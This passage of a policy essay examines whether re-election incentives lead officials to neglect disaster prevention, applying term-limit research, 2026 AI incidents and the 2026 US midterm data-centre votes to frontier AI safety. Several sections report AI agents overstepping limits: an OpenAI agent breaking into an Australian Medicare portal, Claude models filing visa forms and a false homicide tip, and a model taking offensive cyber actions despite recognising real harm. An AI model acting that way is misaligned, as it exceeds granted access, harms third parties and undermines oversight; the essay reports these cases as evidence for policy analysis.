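A legislator's basic honesty and ability are the same in her last term as in the one before, so selection can't explain these declines. Party leaders may cause part of the fall in committee work, since they assign the seats and may prefer to give them to members who need something to show voters. But they have less control over whether members show up for votes.

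The declines are modest, and the measures cover only work that voters can see. A legislator who skipped votes to improve the state's pandemic plan would count as less productive. Fouirnaies and Hall say they don't know what legislators did with the time. They also found no systematic shift in how liberal or conservative legislators' votes were, though some legislators may have moved left and others right.

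### When freedom from re-election could help

Losing the chance of re-election might also improve an official's decisions. *Term limits and electoral accountability* (Smart and Sturm, 2013) models officials who know more than voters about whether an unusual measure is necessary. Some officials want what voters want, while others favour the measure too often for reasons of their own. Voters see whether the official took the measure but never learn whether it was necessary.

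For example, suppose a town needs a costly new flood barrier in 20% of terms. Half of all mayors are honest and would build one only in those terms. The other half have friends in construction and would build in 60% of terms, including every term in which the town needs a barrier. If all mayors follow their own preferences, the honest ones make the right decision every time and the others 60% of the time, so mayors decide correctly 80% of the time on average.

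Voters know that dishonest mayors build barriers three times as often as honest ones, so they re-elect mayors who don't build. If mayors can serve forever and care enough about future terms, none of them builds. That is the right decision in the 80% of terms when the town doesn't need a barrier, but the town also goes without one in every term when it does. Smart and Sturm count an unnecessary barrier and a missing one as equally bad. If a missing barrier could lead to a catastrophe, this outcome is much worse than one would think from the 80% figure.

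A two-term limit makes staying in office less valuable. In the basic model, mayors value office only because it lets them make the decisions they prefer, so they follow their preferences in both terms rather than make a decision they dislike to win a second. Voters still re-elect only mayors who didn't build a barrier, and two-thirds of these are honest, so second-term decisions are right about 87% of the time. Voters gain overall, though they also vote out honest mayors who built a barrier the town needed.

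The result depends on why officials want office. Smart and Sturm show that if mayors value the job itself so highly that they hide their views in the first term and act on them only in the second, a one-term limit can be best for voters. The result also requires that voters rarely discover whether the measure was necessary. If they often did, they could reward good judgment directly and would not need term limits. Voters seldom find out whether protection against a rare disaster was necessary, so the theory fits prevention better than it fits most other government work.

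The theory also predicts that voters do better on average under re-elected lame ducks than under first-term officials, since otherwise they would have no reason to re-elect anyone. The evidence for this is weak. In Alt and colleagues' data, the two groups performed about equally. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan found that Brazilian mayors who could not run again were more corrupt than those who could. Smart and Sturm reply that corrupt mayors may have had other strengths, such as skill at attracting firms, or that voters may be less rational than the model assumes.

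### Three predictions for prevention

None of these studies measured disaster prevention, but they suggest three predictions about what a lame duck would do.

| Prediction | Prevention in the last term | What else should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Lost effort | Falls, if the official had been doing it for votes | Visible work falls too |
| Own beliefs | Rises if she thinks the danger is serious, and falls if she doesn't | Lame ducks differ more from one another |
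| End of courtship | Moves away from what an organised group wanted | The change is largest where elections are close |

The research on legislators gives the best evidence that politicians work less when they cannot run again, but it may have little relevance to prevention. An official who neglected prevention because it won no votes has little of it left to cut. Losing the re-election motive would mainly reduce her work on roads and other projects that voters notice. Prevention could fall only if she had been doing it to please somebody or as part of a general effort that she now gives up.

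If officials follow their own beliefs, the outcome depends on who holds office. A lame duck who privately fears a pandemic can pay for a vaccine stockpile without worrying that voters will call it waste, and one who thinks the danger is imaginary can cancel the stockpile her predecessor built. Average spending might stay the same even if every official changed course. To test the prediction, a researcher would need to know what officials believed before they had reason to say it in public.

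List and Sturm's results support the end-of-courtship explanation, in which an official who cannot run again stops courting particular groups of voters. Prevention then falls in her last term if she had been courting people who wanted protection, and rises if she had been courting people who opposed it. This explanation is easy to confuse with the own-beliefs explanation, because an official who stops courting a group usually goes back to what she wanted all along. But the end-of-courtship explanation requires that a group had been pulling her away from what she wanted. It therefore predicts no change on issues that no organised group votes on, which may often include the prevention of very rare disasters.

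The strongest evidence that elections discourage prevention would be that officials put a larger share of their time and money into prevention once they can no longer run, even if they work less overall. That evidence does not seem to exist yet, and a finding that lame ducks behave differently is not enough on its own to support the claim.

### Restrictions during the pandemic

Baccini and Brodeur (2020), in *Explaining Governors' Response to the COVID-19 Pandemic in the United States*, found that governors without a term limit were about 40% more likely to order residents to stay at home than governors with one, and that they acted sooner. Term-limited governors seem to have made less effort because they had less to gain from voters. But the states without limits include New York and Washington, which had large outbreaks early, so some of the difference may be due to the outbreaks rather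 than term limits.

*Political determinants of COVID-19 restrictions and vaccine rollouts* (Arija Prieto, Antonini and colleagues, 2024) found a smaller difference in the same direction among regional leaders in Italy and Spain between June 2020 and July 2021. Leaders who could run again were 5.8% more likely to tighten restrictions than those who faced a term limit.

Massimo Pulejo and Pablo Querubín compared countries early in the pandemic and concluded that leaders who could run again imposed milder restrictions when an election was near. *Elections and Policies* (2023) examines countries that held elections in the pandemic's first year and also finds that restrictions loosened as the vote approached, mainly in poorer countries, less democratic countries, and countries where people trusted each other less. It finds no significant change in economic support before the vote.

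These findings can all be right. A leader who wants votes will close the bars if most voters fear the virus, and reopen them if most voters fear for their jobs. The chance of re-election can also have a different effect from the approach of election day, since a leader may impose a lockdown two years before a vote, hoping people will forgive her by then. So the pandemic studies support premise 3, but they don't show that seeking votes always leads to too little protection.

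Lockdowns are also a poor guide to what governments do before a disaster. They were in the news every day and voters knew who had ordered them, whereas few voters knew how many masks their government had stored in 2015.

### Why lame ducks may still want votes

An official who can't run for the same office again may run for another. Fouirnaies and Hall found that lame ducks reduced their work more in California and Oklahoma, where reaching the limit in one chamber also barred a legislator from the other. Elsewhere, some lame ducks moved to the other chamber and still needed voters' support. A governor who hopes to become a senator has much the same reason to choose a road instead of a levee as one seeking another term. If she hopes to become president, she may care more about a project that makes national news than about one that protects a single town.

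Party ties can also keep a politician who cannot run again under electoral pressure. She usually wants her party to keep the office, and party leaders may be able to offer her an appointment afterwards. She may therefore drop a tax for flood defences if it would hurt the party's next candidate.

Concern for legacy could push an official towards prevention, particularly if she expects the disaster soon and doesn't want people to remember her for allowing it. But historians, like voters, have trouble recognizing when a disaster has been averted, so an official who wants to be remembered may prefer a visible project, such as a bridge.

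A lame duck may also lose power along with her electoral incentive. Fowler suggests that other officials and bureaucrats may have less reason to work with someone who will soon leave office. She might ask for more prevention money and not get it, and a researcher who looked only at the budget would conclude that she had stopped trying.

Ambition and party loyalty make lame ducks more like officials who can run again, so a small difference between the two groups doesn't prove that elections matter little. Lame ducks' concern for their legacy and their loss of power can also create differences that don't come from reelection incentives. These influences make it hard to use a single official as a test. The current American president, for example, has reached the constitutional limit of two elections, but he still has a party and a legacy to consider when making decisions about AI.

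### Longer terms as a remedy

If officials neglect prevention because the next election is too close, longer terms might help. *Fiscal Policy and Politicians' Term Length* (Cipullo, Franzoni and Klarin, 2025), a working paper from the Barcelona Institute of Economics, uses data from 1937 to 2008 to study 21 American states that extended governors' terms from two years to four. It compares each state with others that still had two-year terms. The change reduced state spending and revenue by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points of GDP, with personal income used as a substitute for GDP. Spending had averaged 7.4% before the change, so the larger estimate is a cut of about 7%.

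Most of the reduction came from current spending (day-to-day running costs) rather than investment. Cipullo and colleagues think this fits the idea that governors with longer terms care more about projects whose benefits come later. But a state can cut running costs without building anything new, and much prevention, such as pump maintenance and emergency drills, is itself a running cost that would be at risk.

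The election calendar explains part of the result. Governors with four-year terms spent as much in election years as those with two-year terms, but less in other years. Longer terms therefore seem to have made high-spending election years less frequent without reducing spending in those years.

The effect of longer terms came mainly from governors who could run again, so longer terms did not work by making governors care less about re-election. The effect was stronger in states with close elections and in states where more households had owned a radio in 1930, since radio ownership suggests better-informed voters. Cipullo and colleagues conclude that a four-year term is worth more to governors than a shorter one, so they work harder to win it. They also found that longer terms attracted candidates who were more likely to have a college degree. A more valuable term should improve the work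 that voters can judge, but it could make an official even less willing to risk her job for prevention that voters can't see.

Legislators with longer terms also seem to work harder. Ernesto Dal Bó and Martín Rossi studied two occasions when members of Argentina's Congress received longer or shorter terms at random, so the two groups should have been equally able. Those with longer terms did more legislative work. Dal Bó and Rossi suggest that a legislator puts more into a project if she will still be in office when it brings her recognition. Longer terms could therefore help with prevention that shows results within a few years, such as a warning system for a river that floods often.

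Longer terms would only modestly improve preparation for rarer disasters. In the worked example, if the road won the official no more votes than before, doubling her term to eight years would lead her to prepare for crises as rare as once in 84 years, instead of once in 42. She would still neglect a crisis that came once in 400 years, and voters would have to wait twice as long to replace her.

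## Where AI catastrophe differs from floods and earthquakes

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from floods, storms and pandemics. It applies to AI only if premise 4 is right and safety measures for frontier AI have the features that lead voters to overlook other kinds of prevention. Some features of AI make the problem worse than it is for floods, and others make it less severe.

| Feature | Floods and earthquakes | AI catastrophe | Effect on the argument |
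|---|---|---|---|
| Past record | Often a century or more | None | Strengthens it |
| Who gains from protection | Mostly the people who pay | People everywhere | Strengthens it, mainly for the world as a whole |
| Election afterwards | Yes | Perhaps not | Strengthens it |
| Who bears the cost | Taxpayers | A few large companies | Strengthens it |
| Form of protection | Largely public spending | Largely rules | Weakens it |
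| Delay before the danger | Often decades | A few years, some experts think | Weakens it |
| Smaller warnings | Common and hard to hide | Common in 2026, but companies often know first | Weakens it somewhat |

### No record to calculate from

If a town has measured its river for a hundred years without a serious flood, its engineers can be fairly confident that the yearly chance of one is below about 3%, because a higher chance would probably have produced a flood by now. The same calculation for frontier AI, starting with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, covers four years without a catastrophe and rules out only a yearly chance above about 53%, which is too loose a limit to be useful. Even that limit assumes the danger stays constant, whereas each year's models are more capable than the last.

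A critic can use flood records to embarrass a governor who neglects the levees, but an official who neglects AI risk can cite whichever expert is least worried, and voters have no record to check the expert against. Long records can still mislead, since no American natural disaster had cost insurers over $1 billion until Hurricane Hugo in 1989. According to the Richmond Fed's *Dealing with Disasters*, Hugo no longer ranks among the country's ten costliest, even after adjusting for inflation.

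Governments have been slow to act even when experts agreed that a danger was real. *The catastrophic primacy of reactivity over proactivity in governmental risk assessment* (JuanGarcia, 2021) gives two British examples. Scientists had warned about Icelandic volcanoes, and a government panel considered the danger in 2005, but Britain added eruptions to its public register of national risks only in 2012, two years after Eyjafjallajökull erupted. Before Covid-19, the same register listed an estimate of up to 100 deaths from a new infectious disease. JuanGarcia chose these cases because they fit the pattern, so they can't show how common it is. Officials could at least consult the history of eruptions and epidemics, which they can't do for AI catastrophes.

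### Benefits that cross borders

A flood wall mostly protects people who can vote for the officials who built it. A technique that prevents an AI takeover protects everyone on Earth, but only about 4% of them are Americans, so a US president who funds the research wins no votes from the rest.

This alone doesn't cause underprovision in the narrow sense, since Shulman and Thornley's bundle passed the test with only American lives counted. But a country acting alone may not be able to protect its people much. Economists distinguish "best-shot" public goods, where one country's success is enough for everybody, from "weakest-link" goods, where everybody's safety depends on the least careful country. Deflecting an asteroid is a best-shot good, and so is much safety research, since other countries can copy a published method.

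Keeping control of dangerous models is closer to a weakest-link good. Suppose the companies in each of five countries together have a 1% yearly chance of causing a global catastrophe, for a combined chance of about 4.9%. If one country eliminates the danger from its own companies, its citizens still face a 3.9% chance, and its leaders would find it hard to explain what the country had gained. The economist Scott Barrett told the Richmond Fed that people are generally more willing to act after a crisis than before it, and that persuading the whole world to act beforehand would be unprecedented.

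### No election afterwards

If AI kills everyone or takes over, voters can't punish the officials who failed to prevent it. Officials still have some incentive to prevent such a catastrophe, because dying in it would remove them from office just as losing an election would.

A politician's fear of dying in an AI catastrophe is a weaker motive than it sounds. Suppose she would pay $1 million to keep her seat and values her life at $10 million, the figure Jones uses. A visible project that adds 10 percentage points to her chance of re-election is worth $100,000 to her. A safety measure would have to reduce her own risk of death by one percentage point to be worth as much. If Ord's estimate of the risk is right, even eliminating it for a four-year term would be worth less to her than the project.

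The more important difference is that nobody could correct the mistake if AI caused human extinction. California approved its flood bonds after watching Katrina, and Britain added volcanoes to its risk register after the ash cloud. With extinction, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom writes in a passage that JuanGarcia quotes, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." This applies only to the worst outcomes. If terrorists used AI to make a virus that killed a million people, the survivors would still hold elections, and the government's handling of the threat would probably affect how they voted.

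### Costs that fall on an organised industry

When a government builds a levee, each taxpayer pays a little, and construction companies have a reason to lobby for more levees. Few businesses have a similar reason to lobby for AI safety rules. Most of the direct cost of these rules falls on a handful of very large companies, which can pay people to track every clause of a bill that most voters have never heard of.

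These companies also help to write the rules. In August 2026, the White House invited AI companies to review its new safety framework (SiliconANGLE, *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework*, 2026). Two days later, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the government and the companies were working on secret safety measures, while lawmakers criticised the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". Officials have good reasons to consult the people who understand the models best, and some security measures have to stay secret. But voters can't tell whether secret measures are strong or weak, which is the difficulty Bueno de Mesquita described for counterterrorism.

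A company can also threaten to leave. Australia plans penalties for frontier AI companies that break new safety rules but has not yet set their size. In The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026), the security expert Olivia Shen points to the A$109.2 million maximum fine the government plans for social media companies. She says a smaller fine would look like "a slap on the wrist", while one that was too large could discourage AI investment. The European Union can fine a company up to 4% of its global revenue under its data protection law, which is more than A$109.2 million for any company with revenue above A$2.73 billion. But Shen notes that AI companies could leave a small market like Australia more easily than they could leave the EU. Voters would notice if they left, but few would notice a fine too low to change a company's behaviour.

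### Rules do not compete with relief

Healy and Malhotra measured how voters responded to government spending, and much of their work compares two uses of a budget. AI safety depends less on public money. Australia's planned standards would require frontier AI companies to let independent evaluators examine their models, maintain security controls during development and deployment, and report incidents quickly, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The companies would pay most of the cost, so the government wouldn't need to raise taxes or divert money from flood relief.

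Enforcement still needs staff. Australia's AI Safety Institute would test the models, but the head of the Australian Computer Society asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)). Most voters can't tell whether a law has competent inspectors behind it. So passing AI rules costs a government less than building levees, but voters will find the quality of the rules at least as hard to judge. The rules may also compete for political support with the investment that officials hope AI will bring.

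### A shorter wait

A politician who builds a levee has often left office before a serious flood tests it. AI may cause serious harm much sooner. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC, *Cyber chief*, 2026). In June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform hacking and that "The timeline is not years, it is months" (quoted in Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). An attack on a power station would be far less severe than the catastrophes that Hubinger and Christiano describe, but they too expect the danger within a few electoral terms at most.

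A short wait matters most if voters and officials neglect prevention because its benefits are distant, and less if they neglect it because successful prevention is invisible. An attack prevented next year is no easier to see than a flood prevented in 2060. An official who cares only about votes supports prevention only if the chance of a crisis during her term exceeds her threshold, which was about 9% in the worked example. A short wait also rules out some remedies, such as training a generation of inspectors, which a government can't do in eighteen months.

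### An AI agent in a Medicare portal

The most promising difference from floods and earthquakes is that smaller AI incidents may reveal the danger before a catastrophe. Several happened in 2026, and the clearest test of how officials respond to them began in Australia.

On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

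Documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, 83 days after the event. It wrote to an email address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff noticed the message about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the message. Local officials can see a flood for themselves, but the government learned of this breach only because the company responsible looked for it and reported it.

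The political response was much faster. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure. The government ordered a rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November. It promised a dedicated regulator and will consider a new crime of "failure to prevent" harmful conduct by an AI model. Labor, the governing party, plans to introduce the legislation in 2027, before the next federal election is due.

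Much of this is prevention, and the government promised it even though Albanese called the direct effects of the breach minor. That is evidence against the view that officials act only after voters have suffered. However, acting was unusually easy politically because the culprit was a foreign company and Australians care a great deal about Medicare.

The breach also expanded an existing plan. Australia had announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2025, before any such incident, and a government security advisory, reported in iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, had warned agencies about a coming "vulnerability storm". In July 2026 ministers published AI safety priorities, which the legal scholar Henry Fraser lists as online harms, privacy, workplace safety, consumer problems such as surveillance pricing, and the government's own use of automated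 decisions. Ordinary people might meet these harms at work or while shopping, and none specifically concerns a company losing control of its own model. But the Australian Labor Party's *AI in Australia's interests* (2026), also published in July, says that the planned AI standards would include safety requirements. The breach therefore seems to have moved frontier AI higher on the agenda and made the proposed rules tougher, but Australia might have adopted some rules without it.

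### Visa forms and a false murder tip

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. One model had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public form, but the department processed none of them. Another had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The company said the cases had "minimal real-world impact", according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

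The White House responded the same day. Its Super Intelligence Force, a new unit that supervises AI development, told all AI companies to report incidents immediately and repair any harm, and called this "not optional". But *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) points out that the statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls the directive a rare attempt by the Trump administration to exert more power over AI developers.

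Most of this directive concerns clean-up. Companies must also adopt safeguards to keep the failures from recurring, but they can choose which ones. Anthropic took the most concrete preventive step by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

### Attacks by people using AI

Criminals caused more of the year's damage than runaway AI agents did. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers exploited the same kinds of weakness as before, but AI made their work faster and cheaper.

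In this case, officials had warned people beforehand. The Five Eyes alert came in June, and the British government announced measures against AI risks in October (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). The NCSC's main advice was to fix ordinary security flaws. This helps prevent this kind of attack but doesn't make an AI model more trustworthy. The agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that organisations had tolerated these flaws "for far too long", and the agency blames "tech on the cheap".

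That sounds like the neglect of levees, but many of the organisations were private companies, which don't face voters. Managers, like ministers, can save money by skipping work whose benefits nobody sees. So elections can't be the only reason people neglect prevention, and a government that ignored votes might neglect it too.

### What small incidents teach

An incident can make voters pay more attention to AI without giving them much information about the risk of a catastrophe, so politicians' reactions don't show what voters learned. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will become uncontrollable. She puts the probability of incidents like the Medicare breach happening by now at 80% if it will, and at 60% even if it won't, because careless companies often release faulty software. After hearing about the breach, she should raise her estimate only to about 13%. The news might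 still affect her vote if she had never thought about the subject before.

After several incidents that do little damage, she may also wrongly conclude that AI accidents are harmless. The most worrying evidence is often the least newsworthy. Anthropic had earlier investigated cybersecurity exercises in which its models attacked real systems. When researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but took offensive actions anyway. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use and stresses that the models kept to the exercises they were given. This result is better evidence about the risk of losing control than twenty unprocessed visa forms, but it is much harder to explain on the evening news.

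Governments can also learn too narrowly. JuanGarcia argues that the countries that coped best with the start of Covid-19 had prepared to respond flexibly to an unknown disease, rather than planning only for familiar threats such as influenza. An AI rule that covers only break-ins to government websites would repeat the influenza planners' mistake. Independent evaluation of models is a better response because evaluators can also look for dangers that haven't yet caused an incident.

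Reporting rules may help most with the lack of a record. The Australian review recommended that the government consider making companies report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, meaning AI behaviour that developers didn't intend. Airlines similarly report near misses as well as crashes. Several years of such reports could show whether models were getting easier or harder to control, though not how likely extinction is. An official could then claim credit for an improvement, and her opponents could check the claim.

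### Visible deployment wins

A visible deployment win is a benefit of AI use or investment that voters can see and an official can take credit for before the next election. It plays the same role as the road in the worked example.

| Win | Who can claim credit | When |
|---|---|---|
| Announced investment | A national leader, governor or mayor | On the day of the announcement, before anyone builds anything |
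| Construction jobs | A governor, mayor or local legislator | During construction, often within one term |
| Tax revenue | A local or state government | After the data centre opens, unless it gave the company a tax exemption |
| Faster public services | The minister or agency that runs the service | When people notice shorter waits |

The Australian government hopes for several visible wins from AI. *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) promises to use AI to improve the services that matter most to Australians. Even the government's announcement of its AI Safety Institute, *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, promotes investment and higher productivity. Productivity matters to living standards, but nobody can see it rise or tell which minister raised it, so it is a much poorer visible win than a passport that arrives in three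 days instead of six weeks.

Announcing an investment is probably the most tempting win for an official, who gets publicity immediately and may have left office before anyone learns whether the company built what it promised. Safety measures can bring publicity too, since a prime minister can open a safety institute as easily as a data centre. Voters may therefore reward the institute's existence regardless of how well it works.

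Safety rules don't always conflict with the political gains from deploying AI. Australian ministers argue that people will use AI more if they trust it, and testing a model in California needn't delay work on a building site in Queensland. The conflict is greatest when a rule would delay a model's release or lead a company to invest elsewhere.

### Visible costs

Deployment also has drawbacks that people can see without knowing anything about AI catastrophe. Data centres use a lot of electricity and often a lot of water, and their cooling equipment can be noisy. Suppose a new one provides 1,500 construction jobs for two years and 100 permanent jobs afterwards, but adds $5 a month to the electricity bills of 400,000 households. The governor may gain votes during construction and lose them once the higher bills arrive. Retrospective voting works well here because people can compare this year's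 bill with last year's, though they may blame a data centre for an increase that had another cause.

Politicians have noticed public concern about AI. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) mentions disputes over data centres, energy use and copyright, as well as public distrust of AI. The Australian government set up its Office of AI on 15 July 2026, almost two months before it learned of the Medicare breach. The office's tasks include energy and water standards for large data centres, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*.

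So voters may restrain AI for reasons unrelated to catastrophe, which weakens the prediction that elected governments will simply promote it. The effect on safety depends on what they restrain. If enough communities refuse new data centres, developers will have less computing power, and the most capable models may arrive later. But if only one county refuses, a developer can build in the next. A developer that pays for its own power supply and installs quieter fans may also satisfy the neighbours and still train the same model.

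## How voters treated AI in the 2026 United States midterms

On 3 November 2026, Americans elected the whole House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and most state governors. AI had hardly mattered in earlier elections, so these midterms were the first large test of whether premise 2, that prevention brings officials little electoral reward, holds for AI.

If the argument is right, candidates should gain few votes by backing safety rules for frontier models, because voters can't see a catastrophe that a rule prevented. Backing deployment should help them more, since it brings new buildings and jobs that voters can see.

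The prediction about deployment failed badly for data centres, the most visible part of AI. The prediction about safety is much harder to judge because few campaigns gave voters a clear choice on the issue.

### Local votes on data centres

Communities in ten states voted on 41 measures about data centres, and the side that wanted less development won 40 of them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed development, including four attempts to rezone land in Wilmington, Ohio. The one exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments. Nine of the 41 measures were advisory.

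Democrats did very well across the country that day, but this can't easily explain the local votes for restrictions. Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said there was little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that voted for them (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

The communities were not a random sample, since some were voting on projects that developers had already proposed. But polls of wider populations gave similar results. In a Gallup survey in May, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community (Newsweek, *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms*, 2026). In October, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new data centres (Trapnell, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, 2026). Opposition may have grown within a year. In September 2025, 44% of Americans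 said they would welcome a data centre nearby (Fortune, 2025), though that question was worded differently.

Voters seem to have given more weight to the drawbacks of data centres than to the investment and jobs, and some doubted the benefits. In focus groups run by Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, people described data centres as "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". When he explained that the buildings help run services such as Netflix, some replied that those services already worked fine.

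As assumed in the argument, voters responded to what they could see, but they saw a drawback instead of the predicted benefit. The measures don't show how voters would treat a minister who used AI to issue passports faster.

### From opposing data centres to choosing a candidate

People can support a ballot measure without choosing candidates who agree with it, as with flood-control bonds.

Exit polls suggest a similar gap for data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most voters who opposed a data centre in their community backed Democrats. But most Republicans opposed one too, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates because party mattered more to them.

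Voters in some races appear to have strongly rewarded opposition to data centres. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all long held by Republicans. Newsweek rated every member of Congress on a scale from "AI Skeptic" to "AI Booster", and 13 of the first 15 House Republicans known to have lost were rated boosters.

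However, Democrats were winning nearly everywhere. They gained more than 40 House seats and, according to the next morning's count in ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026), seven Senate seats. Newsweek's figure also needs a comparison with the Republicans who kept their seats. If about 85% of House Republicans in close races were boosters, one would expect about 13 of 15 losers to be boosters even if no voter cared about AI.

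Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached, but only Shapiro won.

Comparing candidates of the same party would be better. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites one such analysis, which found that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than other Democrats. Reason suggests that the message no longer set them apart, because Republicans had turned against data centres too. Alternatively, candidates in difficult races may have been more likely to use it. In either case, voters might still reward opposition to data centres, but the analysis doesn't show that they do.

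Politicians expected voters to care about data centres. From January to early September, campaigns and outside groups spent more than $45 million on advertisements that mentioned them, according to an NPR analysis in MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026). Both parties ran these advertisements. Democrats in more than 130 races for Congress or governor ran advertisements attacking technology companies or data centres, according to a Semafor report quoted in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026). This is good evidence for premise 3, that officials respond to electoral reward, or at least to the reward they expect.

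### How much AI mattered to voters

Polls gave wildly different answers about the importance of AI, mainly because they asked different questions.

| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*/Siena, October | Most important issue in deciding your vote | Under 0.5% named AI or data centres |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove your vote | 1% chose AI |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Most important problem facing the country | 3% chose AI |
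| NBC News, October | Most important issue facing the country | 3% chose AI data centres |
| NBC News exit poll | How big a factor in your vote | 56% said crucial or major |

The 56% figure doesn't mean that AI decided most people's votes, because voters could call more than one issue a major factor. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more voters cited government corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war than cited AI. The exit poll also may not have measured concern about AI in general. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) describes the question as covering "AI and data centers", while Reason describes it as covering "AI data centers". A voter worried only about data centers raising her electricity bill could have answered yes under either wording.

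The low figures can mislead too. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) notes that AI ranked above crime and gun policy in the *Times*/Siena poll of battleground states, although fewer than 1% named it. It also quotes Brad Carson, who leads the pro-safety network Public First, on the value of voters who care intensely about one subject. The governors List and Sturm studied changed environmental spending for a group about as small as the one that named AI.

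Such voters could give a candidate a respectable reward. As a rough calculation, suppose 3% of voters put AI first, and three-quarters of them choose the candidate who is tougher on it instead of splitting evenly. That candidate gains 0.75 percentage points, about as much as Healy and Malhotra found for raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person.

A gain of 0.75 points would seldom have changed the winner in 2026. Sherrod Brown made data centres central to his Senate campaign in Ohio and called his opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". Brown won by 50% to 45%. Taking 0.75 points from Husted would account for only 1.5 points of that five-point lead.

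### What the campaign money bought

Super PACs provided a second test of how voters treated AI, because several spent money specifically to influence AI policy. These committees may spend without limit on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, attacked candidates they considered too close to the AI industry.

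Reports of the total spending vary because they count different things.

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $72.3 million | AI super PACs' reported spending for or against candidates, up to 6 November (Gage) |
| $79 million | AI super PACs' spending in 68 House and Senate races (Stan) |
| $250 million | AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together (White) |

*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes $170 million of the largest figure to cryptocurrency companies. That leaves about $80 million for AI, which is consistent with the $79 million figure. The $72.3 million figure comes from a different tracker.

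Some larger sums are not campaign spending. The $100 million often associated with Leading the Future is the backing it announced at its launch in August 2025. Anthropic gave another $40 million to a nonprofit linked to Public First, which would raise the campaign spending total to about $112 million if included. But *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its gifts to the nonprofit could not be spent on elections.

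Of the $72.3 million, $44.4 million came from groups that wanted tighter rules and $27.9 million from groups that wanted lighter ones. One of the largest AI companies helped fund the groups that wanted tighter rules.

### Industry candidates in close races

Candidates backed by the AI and cryptocurrency industries lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, according to *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). The industries' groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing sides of competitive races and $28.3 million on the winning sides.

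Much of this has little to do with AI. Cryptocurrency groups spent more than $64 million in Ohio alone, trying to keep Brown out of the Senate. They were also the only industry spenders in two of the other eight defeats. White's count also includes Public First, so the victory of Manny Rutinel, a Colorado Democrat who wants AI regulation, counts as an industry success.

Leading the Future's record is a better guide. Gage reports that its candidates lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. It spent the most on the South Carolina Senate race, between $3.2 million and $4.8 million depending on the source, in support of the Republican Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Three races are a very small sample, and all three losers were Republicans in a very bad year for the party.

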